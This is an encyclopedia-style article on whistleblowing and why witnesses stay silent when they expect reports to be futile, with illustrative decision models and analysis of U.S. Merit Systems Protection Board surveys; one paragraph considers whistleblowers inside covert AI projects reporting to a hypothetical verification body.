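# Perceived efficacy of reporting and the futility of speaking up

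## What it means to expect that a report will change nothing

The perceived efficacy of reporting is a person's belief that reporting a wrong will lead someone to correct it. Futility is the expectation that a report will change nothing. Researchers in management, psychology and public administration study both because people who see wrongdoing at work often keep it to themselves, and many of them give futility as a reason. In 1983 the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees whether they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, and what they had done about it. Most of those who had seen some had told nobody. In the 14 agencies that the Board had also surveyed in 1980, 53 percent of these silent employees said they had not thought anything would be done, and 37 percent cited the risk to themselves, according to the Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal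 Government* (1984). Employees could choose more than one reason. Across the whole executive branch, 61 percent of silent employees said they had not thought anything would be done.

### Whistleblowing, voice and silence

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defines whistleblowing as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organization, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that their employer controls, "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 studies of the intention to report, calls this definition widely accepted.

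The definition's last words refer to a recipient with some power to act. This recipient is necessary because a whistleblower, as Near and Miceli understand the term, lacks the authority to stop the wrong and must persuade someone who has it to step in. An accountant who tells only her husband about false invoices has not blown the whistle. Anyone deciding whether to make a report has to form some view of the person who would receive it.

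Voice means raising ideas, concerns or problems at work, and whistleblowing is one risky kind of voice. The term "voice" comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who contrasted it with exit, or leaving. Most voice is milder than whistleblowing. Near and Miceli distinguish reports of wrongdoing from suggestions, in which an employee proposes a better way of doing something the organization is entitled to do. According to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a well-known review by the management researcher Elizabeth Morrison defines voice more narrowly, as informal upward communication, and excludes whistleblowing to outsiders. Findings about voice therefore need some care when applied to whistleblowers.

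In *Employee silence*, Pinder and Harlos (2001) write about people who feel mistreated at work, and use "silence" to mean withholding their honest judgment from people they see as "capable of effecting change or redress". On this view, an employee who regularly complains to colleagues can still be silent, because the colleagues can't do anything about the problem.

However, this wording excludes the purest case of futility, an employee who stays silent because she thinks nobody could put the matter right. She isn't withholding her concern from anyone she sees as capable of fixing it. Defining silence simply as deliberately withholding a concern would include her, while still excluding employees who noticed nothing or saw nothing wrong.

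### Four beliefs behind one answer

Several steps must succeed for a report to lead to a correction, and a person can doubt any of them. Suppose that mechanics at a bus company's garage sign for brake inspections they never carried out. Four employees know about it and could write to the company's safety officer, but each keeps quiet because they doubt a different step.

1. *I can make a competent report.* An apprentice has watched buses leave without an inspection, but she cannot read the inspection codes and has no copies of the sheets. She thinks the safety officer is attentive, determined and powerful. She doubts that she could tell him anything he could use.
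2. *The recipient will take it seriously.* A driver has photographed the sheets and can show that some of the buses were out on the road at the time. He also lost a quarrel with the garage foreman last month, and he expects the officer to see a grudge. If the officer believed him, he is sure the buses would stop.
3. *The recipient is willing to act.* A senior mechanic expects the officer to believe every word of her memo and then leave it in a drawer, because grounding buses would wreck his punctuality figures. One phone call from him would be enough.
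4. *The recipient is able to act.* A planner expects the officer to believe him and to want the buses off the road. But a contractor runs the garage, and the officer has no authority over it.

All four would say in a survey that a report would change nothing, but it would take quite different things to persuade them otherwise. A short guide to what a report should contain might be enough for the apprentice, while the planner would still expect no change until somebody gave the officer power over contractors.

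If a correction needs every step to succeed, its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. An employee who gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance ends up with about a 41 percent chance of a correction (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so someone with no strong doubt about any step can still think a report more likely to fail than to work. If three steps have a 90 percent chance and one has a 10 percent chance, the result is about 7 percent, whichever step is the weak one. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out corrections that happen another way, such as when a foreman hears of the letter and fixes the problem out of fear.

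Researchers have only partly separated these beliefs. The Merit Systems Protection Board came fairly close to separating willingness from ability by giving employees one reason that nothing *would* be done and another that nothing *could* be done. In 1983, 53 percent of the silent employees in the 14 agencies chose the first and 13 percent the second; in 1980 the figures were 53 and 20 percent. Doubts about willingness seem to have been much more common. However, the comparison is rough, because employees who expected not to be believed, or who thought a remedy was impossible, could also truthfully answer that nothing would be done.

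A questionnaire for measuring silence out of futility mixes the beliefs more thoroughly. Whiteside and Barclay (2012), in *Echoes of Silence*, used an existing scale of five statements and averaged the answers. One statement is that the speaker's view would make no difference. Others are that people would dismiss it or take little notice, which is a doubt about being heard. Another is that the speaker lacks confidence in the idea, which is a doubt about the report itself, and the last concerns a lack of time or opportunity. A high average may come from any of these. Whiteside and Barclay dropped the confidence statement in one of their experiments because they had told participants the idea was good.

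Nicholls and colleagues' catalogue of influences on reporting lists self-efficacy, a person's confidence in being able to do something, under personal factors, and the expected impact of a report under outcome expectancies. But outcome expectancies also include hostility and damage to one's career, so the category combines what people expect to happen to the wrongdoing with what they expect to happen to themselves if they report it.

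Near and Miceli argue that reporting looks less effective to employees who distrust the recipient's capacity to bring about change. They mention the experiences of earlier whistleblowers, the backlog of complaints and the stated views of top management, all of which an employee might use to judge the recipient. A long backlog is mostly evidence about ability, since the office may be willing to act but have too many complaints to handle. Management's statements are evidence about willingness, though weak evidence because they are easy to make. An earlier whistleblower's experience can bear on either, and on how dangerous it is to report.

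### Futility and fear

Futility is the expectation that reporting a wrong won't get it corrected, which is different from the fear of being punished for reporting it. A nurse may expect her hospital to replace a faulty pump but punish her for mentioning it, while a colleague in another ward may expect neither punishment nor a new pump.

Psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without being punished or humiliated, concerns fear rather than futility. SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists, says that psychological safety makes people more comfortable speaking up because it reduces the risk. Reducing the risk does not make people expect that speaking up will change anything. In some offices, people complain freely at every meeting and the manager thanks them warmly, but they raise the same complaints the next month.

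Pinder and Harlos named the two kinds of silence quiescence and acquiescence. Quiescence, or self-protective silence, means holding information back to avoid trouble, while acquiescence, or resigned silence, means saying nothing because one has stopped expecting speaking up to achieve anything. In Whiteside and Barclay's workplace examples, an employee who knows that a supervisor is trading fraudulently but says nothing for fear of losing his job is protecting himself. An employee who knows of a dangerous work environment but says nothing because she thinks the organization will not deal with it is resigned.

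Self-protective and resigned silence differ in more than motive. Self-protective silence is active. The employee has weighed the alternatives and chosen silence, and he may speak once the danger has passed, for instance after he has found another job. Resigned silence is passive, and finding another job does not obviously end it. *Voice in the Void* (Andrieu, Milhabet and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a deep acceptance that one's voice cannot affect the situation, and compares it to learned helplessness, in which people or animals give up after repeated efforts have had no effect. Resigned silence is therefore more settled than a single judgment of futility. An engineer who thinks it useless to report one particular contract may still speak up about everything else.

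Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, argued against treating silence as simply the opposite of voice, and sorted both by motive. They described three kinds of silence: resigned, self-protective and prosocial, the last of which means keeping quiet for the sake of others, such as to protect a colleague's confidence. Silence is harder for a manager to interpret than voice because the three kinds look alike from the outside. A manager who receives no reports has to guess whether the staff are content, loyal, frightened or resigned.

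Two experiments by Whiteside and Barclay bear on whether people distinguish futility from fear. Business students imagined working for a company that treated its staff either fairly or unfairly. In one experiment, 91 students imagined having an idea for improving the storage system; in the other, 152 imagined knowing of serious health and safety violations at a meat-processing plant. They rated from 1 to 5 how much statements of futility and of fear had influenced their decision whether to speak.

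| Situation | Reason | Fair company | Unfair company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage idea | Futility | 2.24 | 3.13 |
| Storage idea | Fear | 2.77 | 3.14 |
| Meat-plant violations | Futility | 1.72 | 2.58 |
| Meat-plant violations | Fear | 2.96 | 3.38 |

The answers on futility and on fear formed statistically distinct groups, and unfairness raised futility at least twice as much as it raised fear. The rise in fear over the storage idea just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fear scored higher than futility throughout, and by a wide margin at the meat plant, where the issue was dangerous. These were students imagining a job, so the averages are weak evidence of which reason is stronger in real workplaces, but better evidence that the two can change separately.

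In practice, employees often believe both that reporting is futile and that it is risky. An employee who sees a company punish a colleague for reporting a fault learns that reporting is dangerous, and probably also concludes that the company does not want to fix the fault. The Merit Systems Protection Board let employees tick both reasons, so its percentages for futility and for risk may include some of the same people.

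### Internal and external channels

An internal channel leads to someone inside the organization, such as a supervisor, an ombudsman or an audit department, while an external channel leads to a regulator, the police, a member of parliament, a newspaper or another outsider. Some scholars reserve the word whistleblowing for external reports. Near and Miceli included both kinds, partly because they thought anyone who goes around the chain of command challenges the organization's authority, even if the report stays internal. They were unsure whether reporting to one's own boss is different, and thought only research covering every type of reporter could settle the question.

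Each of the four beliefs can change with the reporting channel, so "nothing would be done" is unclear unless it specifies by whom. The bus planner who sees no point in writing to the safety officer might write to the transport regulator, who can take away the contractor's license. A reporter at the local paper might be eager to run the story but has no power to take buses off the road, so the planner would be relying on the article to push someone else to act.

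People who doubt an internal channel can stay silent or report outside the organization. Near and Miceli expected people to choose an external channel when internal complaints had failed or looked less effective, when they feared the consequences of complaining internally, or when they did not know the internal procedure. They cite case studies in which most corporate whistleblowers thought of themselves as loyal employees and went public only after they had complained to their own managers, who rebuffed and punished them.

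Willingness to report misconduct varies widely by channel. *Whistleblower Protection* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a survey of 1,055 federal employees. Among the roughly 820 who had not ruled out reporting misconduct, about 50 percent were greatly or very greatly willing to use a government hotline, 43 percent to tell a supervisor or other manager, 21 percent to tell a member of Congress, and 12 percent to tell the news media. These answers do not separate doubts about results from fear, loyalty or unfamiliarity with the channels. Unfamiliarity was common. About 61 percent of the full sample felt they had at best some of the information they needed about where to report, and another 8 percent could not judge.

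An international verification body, which checks whether states keep an agreement, would be an unusual external channel. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material. No such body exists for AI, though researchers have proposed ways of verifying an AI agreement. If states agreed to forbid or restrict some kinds of AI development, a state or company might hide that development in a covert AI project. Inspectors can count the machines at a site they know about, but they would first have to find a hidden one, and a data center training a forbidden model may look from the outside much like one doing permitted work. An engineer or technician on the project would know where the machines are and what they are running, and could tell inspectors where to look. Nobody has measured how such a person's beliefs about the body would affect the decision to come forward, so any answer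 has to be inferred from workplaces and from international bodies in other fields.

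## Theories of how expected results enter the decision to report

Witnesses consider more than what a report would achieve when they decide whether to make one. An engineer who thinks an inspectorate is ineffective may still write to it because her conscience troubles her, while a colleague who trusts it completely may keep quiet because he has a mortgage and fears losing his job. Psychologists, management researchers and economists have proposed several accounts of how these considerations combine, and a single inequality expresses much of what the accounts have in common.

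### A simple decision rule

Suppose a witness compares reporting with staying silent, and counts silence as zero. She reports if

P(believed) × P(willing, if believed) × P(able, if willing) × V + E > C

V is the value she puts on stopping the wrong, including its value to other people she cares about. E is the expressive benefit, which is what she gains from reporting even if nothing changes, such as the relief of having done her duty. C is the personal cost she expects, including the chance of losing her job. "Believed" covers both whether she can make a competent report and whether the recipient takes it seriously.

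For example, a laboratory technician might know that her company falsifies water tests. She thinks the regulator has an 80 percent chance of believing her, a 50 percent chance of acting if it believes her, and a 40 percent chance of succeeding if it acts, so the chance of a correction is 16 percent. On an arbitrary scale, stopping the fraud is worth 100 to her, the expressive benefit of reporting is 5, and the expected harm to her from reporting is 30. Reporting is therefore worth 16 + 5 = 21, which is less than the expected harm, and she stays silent. Then she learns that the regulator has just prosecuted a similar company, and she now thinks it is 90 percent likely to act if it believes her. This raises the chance of a correction to 28.8 percent and the value of reporting to 33.8, so she reports.

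The same news would have done almost nothing if she had thought the regulator powerless:

| Case | Believed | Willing | Able | Chance of correction | Benefit of reporting | Decision at a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 16% | 21 | Silence |
| More willing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 28.8% | 33.8 | Report |
| Almost powerless | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.8% | 5.8 | Silence |
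| Almost powerless, more willing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.4% | 6.4 | Silence |

Raising one probability raises the product by the size of the increase times the other two probabilities and V. The extra willingness adds 12.8 points when ability is 0.4 but about 0.6 points when ability is 0.02. A given increase therefore adds most when it goes to the lowest probability. From the technician's starting beliefs, raising ability by ten percentage points would add 4 points, while the same increase in credibility would add only 2.

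The rule counts silence as zero, which ignores the chance that the fraud comes to light anyway. In that case, the benefit of her report is only the difference it makes. What she stands to lose may also depend on the result, since a manager who has lost his own job can't fire her. Few people multiply probabilities before reporting to a regulator, so the rule is more useful for working out which changes should matter, and when, than for describing how people think.

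### Where the rule comes from

The multiplication comes from expectancy theory, the psychologist Victor Vroom's 1964 account of motivation at work. The theory has three parts: the expectancy that an action will bring about some immediate outcome, the instrumentality of that outcome in producing further outcomes, and the valence of those further outcomes, meaning how much the person wants or dreads them. Near and Miceli applied the theory to whistleblowing. The immediate outcomes of a report might be that managers pay attention, the public hears of the wrong, or people find out who complained. Those outcomes can lead to better practices, retaliation, or support from family and co-workers. In the rule above, being believed is the immediate outcome, and the recipient's willingness and ability determine whether it leads to a correction.

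Near and Miceli then went further than expectancy theory requires, suggesting that perceived efficacy may be a necessary condition for reporting. On this view, an observer who expects no result doesn't reach the point of considering retaliation. They cited two earlier studies in which people's willingness to complain again was associated with a perceived change in managers' attitudes and not with retaliation. But those people had all complained at least once, and someone who has never dared to complain may well think about retaliation first.

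The inequality has no such order, so it leads to different advice. If efficacy is a necessary condition, offering anonymity to a witness who expects reporting to achieve nothing will not change her decision. Under the inequality, the technician would report even to a useless regulator if anonymity cut her expected cost from 30 to 4, because the expressive benefit alone is worth 5.

Near and Miceli also considered an account based on B. F. Skinner's work on reinforcement, in which employees don't forecast results. Employees who have repeatedly seen others succeed in opposing wrongdoing learn to treat new wrongdoing as a cue to act, while those who have seen complainants punished learn not to act. The two accounts often predict the same behavior, but they differ when a regulator gains new powers. An employee who forecasts results should change her decision as soon as she hears of the powers,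 while one who acts from learned habit should change only after she has watched the regulator use them.

The terms in the rule are also correlated. A more serious wrong increases V, and Near and Miceli expected it to raise perceived efficacy, and so the probabilities multiplying V, because other people would think the wrong worth attention. They also expected personality to affect perceived efficacy. People with an internal locus of control, who think their own actions largely determine what happens to them, should expect more from a report than colleagues who attribute what happens to luck or powerful people, even when both would write to the same office.

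Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) adds another option, which is to leave. He argued that leaving has fairly certain results while complaining has uncertain ones, so people who could leave will stay and complain only if they think improvement is likely enough. The technician will then report only if reporting is worth more to her than both silence and quitting. After the news of the prosecution, reporting is worth 3.8 points more than silence. If leaving quietly for another laboratory is worth 10 points more to her than staying and saying nothing, she will resign and the fraud will continue. But Near and Miceli expected people with other jobs available to blow the whistle more often, since they depend less on their employer. A good job market gives people less to lose by reporting but also makes leaving more attractive, and theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

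In 1986 the management researcher Jill Graham proposed a model of principled dissent, meaning protest at work on grounds of conscience. In her model, dissent depends on how serious the issue seems, how responsible the person feels for responding, and how feasible a response looks. Feasibility resembles the probabilities and costs in the rule. Personal responsibility is harder to place in Vroom's scheme, and here it belongs mostly in E. It would explain why an internal auditor reports a false invoice while a driver at the same company, with the same opinion of management, ignores it.

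All of these accounts concern what the witness expects, which may be wrong. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Near and Miceli examined what reports achieve and found hardly any empirical research on when whistleblowers get wrongdoing stopped. They argued that it is inappropriate to encourage whistleblowing without knowing something about when it works. If a publicity campaign had raised the technician's belief in the regulator's willingness from 0.5 to 0.9 while the regulator stayed just as reluctant, she would have borne the full burden of reporting for a 16 percent chance of success.

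### When the recipient responds to the tips

Regulators decide how to treat tips partly by the kind of tips they get, and witnesses decide whether to send tips partly by how they expect regulators to respond. In *The Response to Whistleblowing by Regulators*, Savage and Hyde write, "Regulators need whistleblowers; whistleblowers need regulators." The discussion so far has left out this mutual influence by treating the recipient's behavior as fixed.

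An example with invented numbers shows how this dependence can produce two different outcomes. Each year 100 people in an industry witness a violation. Ten would report it regardless, 30 never would, and 60 would report it only if they expected an investigation. The regulator also receives 20 baseless complaints, which it can't distinguish from genuine ones, and it considers investigating worthwhile only if at least half of all tips are genuine.

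If witnesses expect no investigations, only the ten report. Just a third of the 30 tips are then genuine, so the regulator ignores them all, as the witnesses expected. If witnesses expect investigations, 70 report, 78 percent of the 90 tips are genuine, and the regulator investigates, again as expected. With the same people, law and regulator, the industry can therefore settle at either few tips and little action or many tips and much action. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium because nobody gains by changing course alone.

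In this example, baseless complaints keep the regulator from investigating. *Whistle-Blower Protection*, a model and laboratory experiment by the economists Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, includes the same mechanism: fraudulent reports weaken prosecutors' incentive to investigate, and so weaken deterrence. If a filter cut the baseless complaints by half, to ten, half of the tips would be genuine even in the bad outcome, and the regulator would start investigating. It would also start if twenty people, rather than ten, reported regardless of results. A regulator could also investigate at a loss for a few years until witnesses noticed.

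Successful investigations can reduce the number of tips by deterring violations, which leaves less to report. A year with few tips may therefore mean either that companies are obeying the law or that witnesses have given up. Success can also bring in more tips than a small office can respond to properly. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) cite criticism that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. They think handling tips well is important for attracting later ones. Ignoring true tips discourages whistleblowers, and punishing companies over false ones encourages wrongdoing, because a company that expects a fine either way has less reason to obey the law.

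*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) identifies a problem with trying to encourage tips by acting on every credible one. In its model, an authority relies on a potential whistleblower to tell it whether someone is misbehaving, and the suspect can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. Suppose a factory manager tells his only safety officer that he will fire her if inspectors ever turn up. If inspectors come only after a report and the threat keeps her quiet, he never has to carry it out. If they also visit some factories unprompted, he will sometimes have to either fire an officer who said nothing or show that he was bluffing.

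Unprompted visits also make it harder to identify the source. If one officer in five reports, and inspectors visit after 90 percent of reports and never otherwise, a visit proves that the officer reported. If they also visit 30 percent of factories where nobody reported, a visit means only a 43 percent chance that the officer did. When an authority's actions follow reports too closely, a witness should be more confident that it is willing to act, but she may also expect more harm from reporting, which can stop reports altogether.

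Heyes and Kapur, in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (2009), reached a related conclusion by modeling several psychological theories of why employees blow the whistle. They found that the best policy depends on which theory is right. In general, it does not include the harshest penalties or routine pursuit of every complaint, even if pursuing complaints is free. For example, an employee who wants revenge on her employer may welcome a ruinous fine. But if she wants a dangerous machine repaired and expects the fine to close the plant and put her friends out of work, the harsher response lowers V and she may keep quiet.

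In a 2008 model by the political scientist Michael Ting, an employee can go over a manager's head to a politician who has the power to overrule the manager. But protecting whistleblowers can make it harder for the manager to motivate employees. Protection is purely beneficial if the manager tends to reject projects. If the manager tends to approve bad ones, the loss of effort may outweigh the value of the information, and the politician may even do best to ban whistleblowing. A recipient may thus discourage reports for reasons other than hiding wrongdoing.

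Rewards can change where people report. Iwasaki (2025) modeled employees who can report internally or to a regulator that pays for information. As the external reward rises, internal reporting first becomes more likely, then less likely, and finally stops. One possible explanation is that a moderate reward makes internal reporting more effective by giving managers a reason to fix problems before anyone goes outside, while a very large one makes it foolish to tell managers first. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* (Collier, 2026) describes a model by the accounting researcher Zheng in which very high rewards make whistleblowing less likely because employers stop sharing the information employees would need to report a problem. In the decision rule, this lowers an employee's chance of making a credible report.

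### Why several witnesses may wait for one another

When several people know about the same wrongdoing, each has to guess what the others will do. How that guess affects the decision to report depends on whether one report is enough.

When one report is enough to stop wrongdoing, witnesses face what the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each of five colleagues values stopping a fraud at 100, any single report would certainly stop it, and whoever reports loses 30. Any of them would report if she were the only witness, but with five, each would rather someone else did it. If they cannot coordinate and all reason alike, each stays silent with the probability q that makes reporting and silence equally good. Reporting is worth 70. Silence is worth 100 unless the other four are also silent, which happens with probability q⁴ and leaves everyone with nothing. The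 two options are equal when q⁴ = 0.3, so each colleague stays silent about 74 percent of the time, and nobody reports in about 22 percent of cases. With two witnesses, the chance that nobody reports is 9 percent.

Doubts about the recipient make people more likely to wait for someone else to report. If all five think a report has only a 50 percent chance of working, its expected value to each of them falls from 100 to 50, and the chance that all five stay silent rises from 22 to 53 percent. If they think a report has less than a 30 percent chance of working, nobody reports. Clearly assigning responsibility to one person helps because everyone then knows whose job it is, but the outcome then depends on that person's beliefs about the recipient.

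In other cases one report is too weak, and witnesses need others to corroborate it. Cheng and Hsiaw (2020), in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, modeled employees of a manager who may have harassed several of them. Several reports together establish a pattern, so a victim who is unsure whether others will report has less reason to do so herself. In their model, victims under-report if and only if the manager's misconduct is widespread, which is when other victims could corroborate their reports. Kapon, who studies how an authority can get people to inform, describes the same kind of problem with two potential informers. There is an equilibrium in which both inform, but there may also be one in which neither does.

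Pei and Strulovici (2019) argue in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* that heavy punishment for abuse can discourage victims from reporting it. In their model, a would-be abuser with a lot to lose from conviction has less reason to abuse a second person once he has abused one. A victim who understands this suspects that she is the only one and that nobody will support her account. Reporting is more worthwhile if others report too, so she is less inclined to do it. When punishment is extremely heavy, reports carry almost no information and abuse is very likely. One of their remedies is to punish convicted abusers less severely, which would be hard to defend in public.

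The volunteer's dilemma and the corroboration problem call for opposite messages to witnesses. Learning that a colleague has already come forward gives witnesses less reason to report if one report is enough, but more reason if the authorities need several. When corroboration is needed, an office could keep each report sealed until a second one arrives about the same person, so that nobody has to come forward alone, but this could delay a correction indefinitely in cases where one report would have been enough.

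### Reporting as duty

A rival view holds that expected results do not matter to most people who report, who do it because they think it is right or because they could not live with having said nothing. On this view, nearly all the weight in the decision rule belongs to E, the expressive term. E can also be negative, since an employee who feels that informing on colleagues is a betrayal has an expressive reason to stay silent.

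Beri and Baker's cases at first seem to strongly support the rival view. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and searched interviews and news reports for each person's motives. At least 26 had moral reasons, often alongside others such as a grudge. In 12 cases the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report, in five they had no such doubt, and in 13 there was too little evidence to tell. So at least 40 percent reported despite doubting that it would work.

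But a moral motive need not be expressive. A nurse who reports a faulty ventilator to save her patients' lives is acting morally, but she cares only about the result. Someone who doubts that a report will work can also have good reason to make it for the sake of the result. If she sees a 10 percent chance of preventing a disaster, and rates the disaster at 1,000 and the harm to herself from reporting at 30, she should expect reporting to do more good than harm. The sample also consists entirely of people who did report, most of them famous for it. Beri and Baker acknowledge that it lacks cases in which nobody reported the wrong, so it cannot show how many other witnesses had the same doubts and kept quiet.

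Half of these whistleblowers made their first report inside the organization and half outside it, but at least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider. Someone who only wants a clear conscience could stop after telling the boss. Moving on to a more independent recipient makes more sense for someone who wants the wrongdoing to end, although a person with a demanding conscience might also keep reporting until somebody acts.

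The two views differ most clearly when efficacy falls to zero. If people report only for results, reporting stops, and protecting them from retaliation will not restart it. If they report only from duty, reporting continues at the same rate, and a regulator that has lost its powers will keep receiving tips it cannot act on. The decision rule allows for both motives and predicts that reporting will fall until only people for whom E is greater than C still report. Protection should then increase reporting, because lowering C leads more people with modest expressive motives to report.

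This prediction assumes that the sense of duty stays fixed while efficacy changes, which may not be true. Many people feel no obligation to make a gesture that helps nobody, so their sense of duty may weaken as the chance of success falls. Even conscientious employees will then behave as if they cared only about results. The decision to stay silent can also change beliefs about efficacy. A witness who stays silent out of fear may persuade herself that a report would have been useless, because that is easier to live with than having been afraid.

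## What employees say kept them silent

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals and monitors the civil service, surveyed employees in 1980, 1983 and 1992 and asked those who had witnessed wrongdoing but not reported it why they kept quiet. The reason they chose most often was that reporting would be futile. In 2010 the Board asked employees what would affect their decision to report wrongdoing if they saw it. It eventually concluded that federal employees care more about whether their agency will act than about anything unpleasant that might happen to them.

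The data support a weaker conclusion than the Board's. Many employees doubt that anyone will act, mostly because they think the recipient is unwilling. But they cite fear almost as often as futility under some wordings, and slightly more often under one. A figure behind the Board's conclusion also appears to contain a misprint.

### Why silent witnesses kept quiet

For each survey, the Merit Systems Protection Board drew a random sample of employees and asked them about the past 12 months. The Board's *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981) describes the first survey, *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) describes the 1992 survey, and *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) describes the 2010 survey.

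| Survey | Employees contacted | Response rate | Had seen illegal or wasteful activity | Who answered about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | About 13,000, in 15 agencies | 66% | 45% | Silent witnesses |
| 1983 | About 7,600, across the executive branch | 65% | 23% | Silent witnesses |
| 1992 | 20,851, across the executive branch | 64% | 18% | Silent witnesses |
| 2010 | 71,970, in 24 departments and agencies | 58% | 11% | Everyone |

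At least a third of the employees never replied. Employees who think reporting is futile may think the same of answering questionnaires, in which case the surveys understate how many hold that belief. In 1980 the questionnaires were also distributed by the agencies' inspectors general, who investigate fraud and waste, and employees who distrusted the inspectors general may well have chosen not to reply.

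The two statements about futility were that silent witnesses "did not think that anything would be done to correct the activity" and that they did not think anything "could" be done. The Board treated a third statement, that reporting was too great a risk, as fear of reprisal.

| Reason | 1980 | 1983 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing would be done | 53% | 53% | 59% |
| Nothing could be done | 20% | 13% | 10% |
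| Too great a risk | 20% | 37% | 28% |

The 1980 and 1983 columns cover the 14 agencies that the Board surveyed in both years. The 1992 column covers the whole executive branch. The 1983 figures for the whole branch were 61 percent for "would" and 34 percent for risk.

By 1992, silent witnesses were six times as likely to doubt that anything would be done as to doubt that anything could be done. The Merit Systems Protection Board took this as a sign that these witnesses had little confidence that the people receiving their reports would be willing to act. Those people were usually managers. Among all witnesses in 1992, 36 percent told their immediate supervisor, while fewer than 1 percent told any one of the news media, the General Accounting Office or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowers' disclosures and complaints of reprisal.

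The kind of wrongdoing probably matters. In 1983, 1992 and 2010, witnesses most often named waste caused by a badly managed program as the most serious problem. The obvious person to tell is often the manager who runs the program or a superior who approved it, and either may prefer to leave the matter alone. Witnesses might have fewer doubts about whether an outside inspectorate with no stake in the program is willing to act, and more about whether it is able to. The surveys do not show whether this is so, because silent witnesses were not asked which recipient they had in mind.

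Employees also had doubts about more independent investigators. In 1980 the Merit Systems Protection Board asked employees who had heard of their inspector general's office whether it would carefully consider an allegation. A quarter weren't sure, and of the rest only 55 percent were confident. Among those with a good idea of the office's job, 59 percent were confident, compared with 31 percent of those with only a vague idea. Learning about an office may build confidence in it, though people who already trust an office may also take more interest in what it does.

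In 1980 the share of silent witnesses who thought nothing would be done ranged from 45 percent at the Environmental Protection Agency to 61 percent at the Department of Energy, and the share citing risk ranged from 11 to 28 percent. In all 15 agencies, more silent witnesses cited futility than risk, by at least 25 percentage points. The Department of Energy was at or near the top on both measures, so an agency's employees can be both unusually doubtful that reporting will help and unusually afraid to report.

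The rise in risk between 1980 and 1983 is hard to interpret. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board saw it as a sign of growing fear, and noted that the share of people who stayed unidentified when they reported had risen from 24 to 41 percent. But the share of witnesses who kept quiet hardly changed, from 70 to 69 percent.

The two surveys may have picked up different kinds of wrongdoing. In 1980 employees marked which of ten listed activities they had seen, while in 1983 they first answered a single yes-or-no question. The share who had seen something fell from 45 to 25 percent, and the share of silent witnesses who thought the matter too unimportant to report fell from 12 to 1 percent. Employees may have recalled less petty waste when asked the single question, leaving more of the serious cases in which reporting is dangerous. The Board doubted that changes in method alone could explain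 so large a drop in observed wrongdoing, but even a partial effect would make the rise in fear look bigger than it was. The 1983 percentages also come from only 324 silent witnesses, against about 2,400 in 1980, so sampling error alone could shift them by about five points.

By 1992, half of all witnesses had told someone other than a friend, relative or co-worker, up from 30 percent in 1983, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board. But among those who stayed silent, the share who gave futility as a reason barely changed, from 61 percent to 59 percent.

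These percentages describe only people who are still silent, so they are a poor measure of progress. If 70 percent of witnesses keep quiet, and 61 percent of those expect nothing to be done, then 43 percent of all witnesses are silent and expect nothing to be done. The same calculation gives at most 30 percent for 1992. A campaign could convince thousands of employees that reports get results and still leave the survey figure unchanged, because those employees would report what they saw and no longer answer the question about silence.

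### Choosing incentives and rating them

In 1980 the Board also asked all respondents, including those who had seen nothing wrong, which two conditions on a list would most encourage them to report. Eighty-one percent chose knowing that something would be done to correct the activity. Protection from any sort of reprisal came second, at 41 percent, and 28 percent chose being able to report anonymously. Only 2 percent chose a cash reward.

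The large gap disappeared in 1992, when the Board instead asked employees to rate each condition separately. Sixty-nine percent called correction "very important," and the same share said so of protection.

Both results could come from the same people. Suppose a purchasing officer would report a crooked contract only if she expected an investigation and felt safe. On a rating scale, she would mark both correction and protection from reprisal as very important. If she could choose only two items, she might pick correction and anonymity, since her boss can't easily punish someone he can't identify. She would then leave protection from reprisal unselected, even though she chose anonymity for safety.

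Asking employees to choose two conditions measures their priorities, while asking for ratings measures which conditions they consider important at all. An agency that can afford only one improvement should probably give more weight to the choices. But a high rank for correction doesn't mean that employees would report without protection. If the purchasing officer needs both, she still won't report to an agency that starts investigating every complaint but does nothing about reprisals.

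The top consideration on the rating scale was whether the activity might endanger people's lives, ahead of both correction and protection. In 1992, 96 percent of employees said this would be very important, and 91 percent said so in 2010. In the decision rule, such danger raises the value of stopping the wrong. This fits what witnesses did in 1992, when 78 percent of those who had seen a danger to public health or safety reported it, compared with 35 percent of those who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit. The Board suggested that witnesses might see misuse of position as less serious, or might have less faith that anyone would correct it.

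### A probable misprint in the 2010 results

The Board used a similar rating question in 2010. A chart in its report shows that correction would be important to 90 percent of employees and protection from reprisal to 62 percent. The Board concluded, based partly on this 28-point gap, that agency action matters more than fear.

The chart combines "very important" and "somewhat important" answers, which the report's appendix lists separately. For protection from reprisal, the appendix gives 59.3 percent "very important", 2.5 percent "somewhat important", 10.3 percent "neither important nor unimportant", 1.7 percent "somewhat unimportant" and 3.1 percent "unimportant". These add up to 76.9 percent, while the answers for each of the other eight conditions in the same question add up to between 99 and 100.1 percent.

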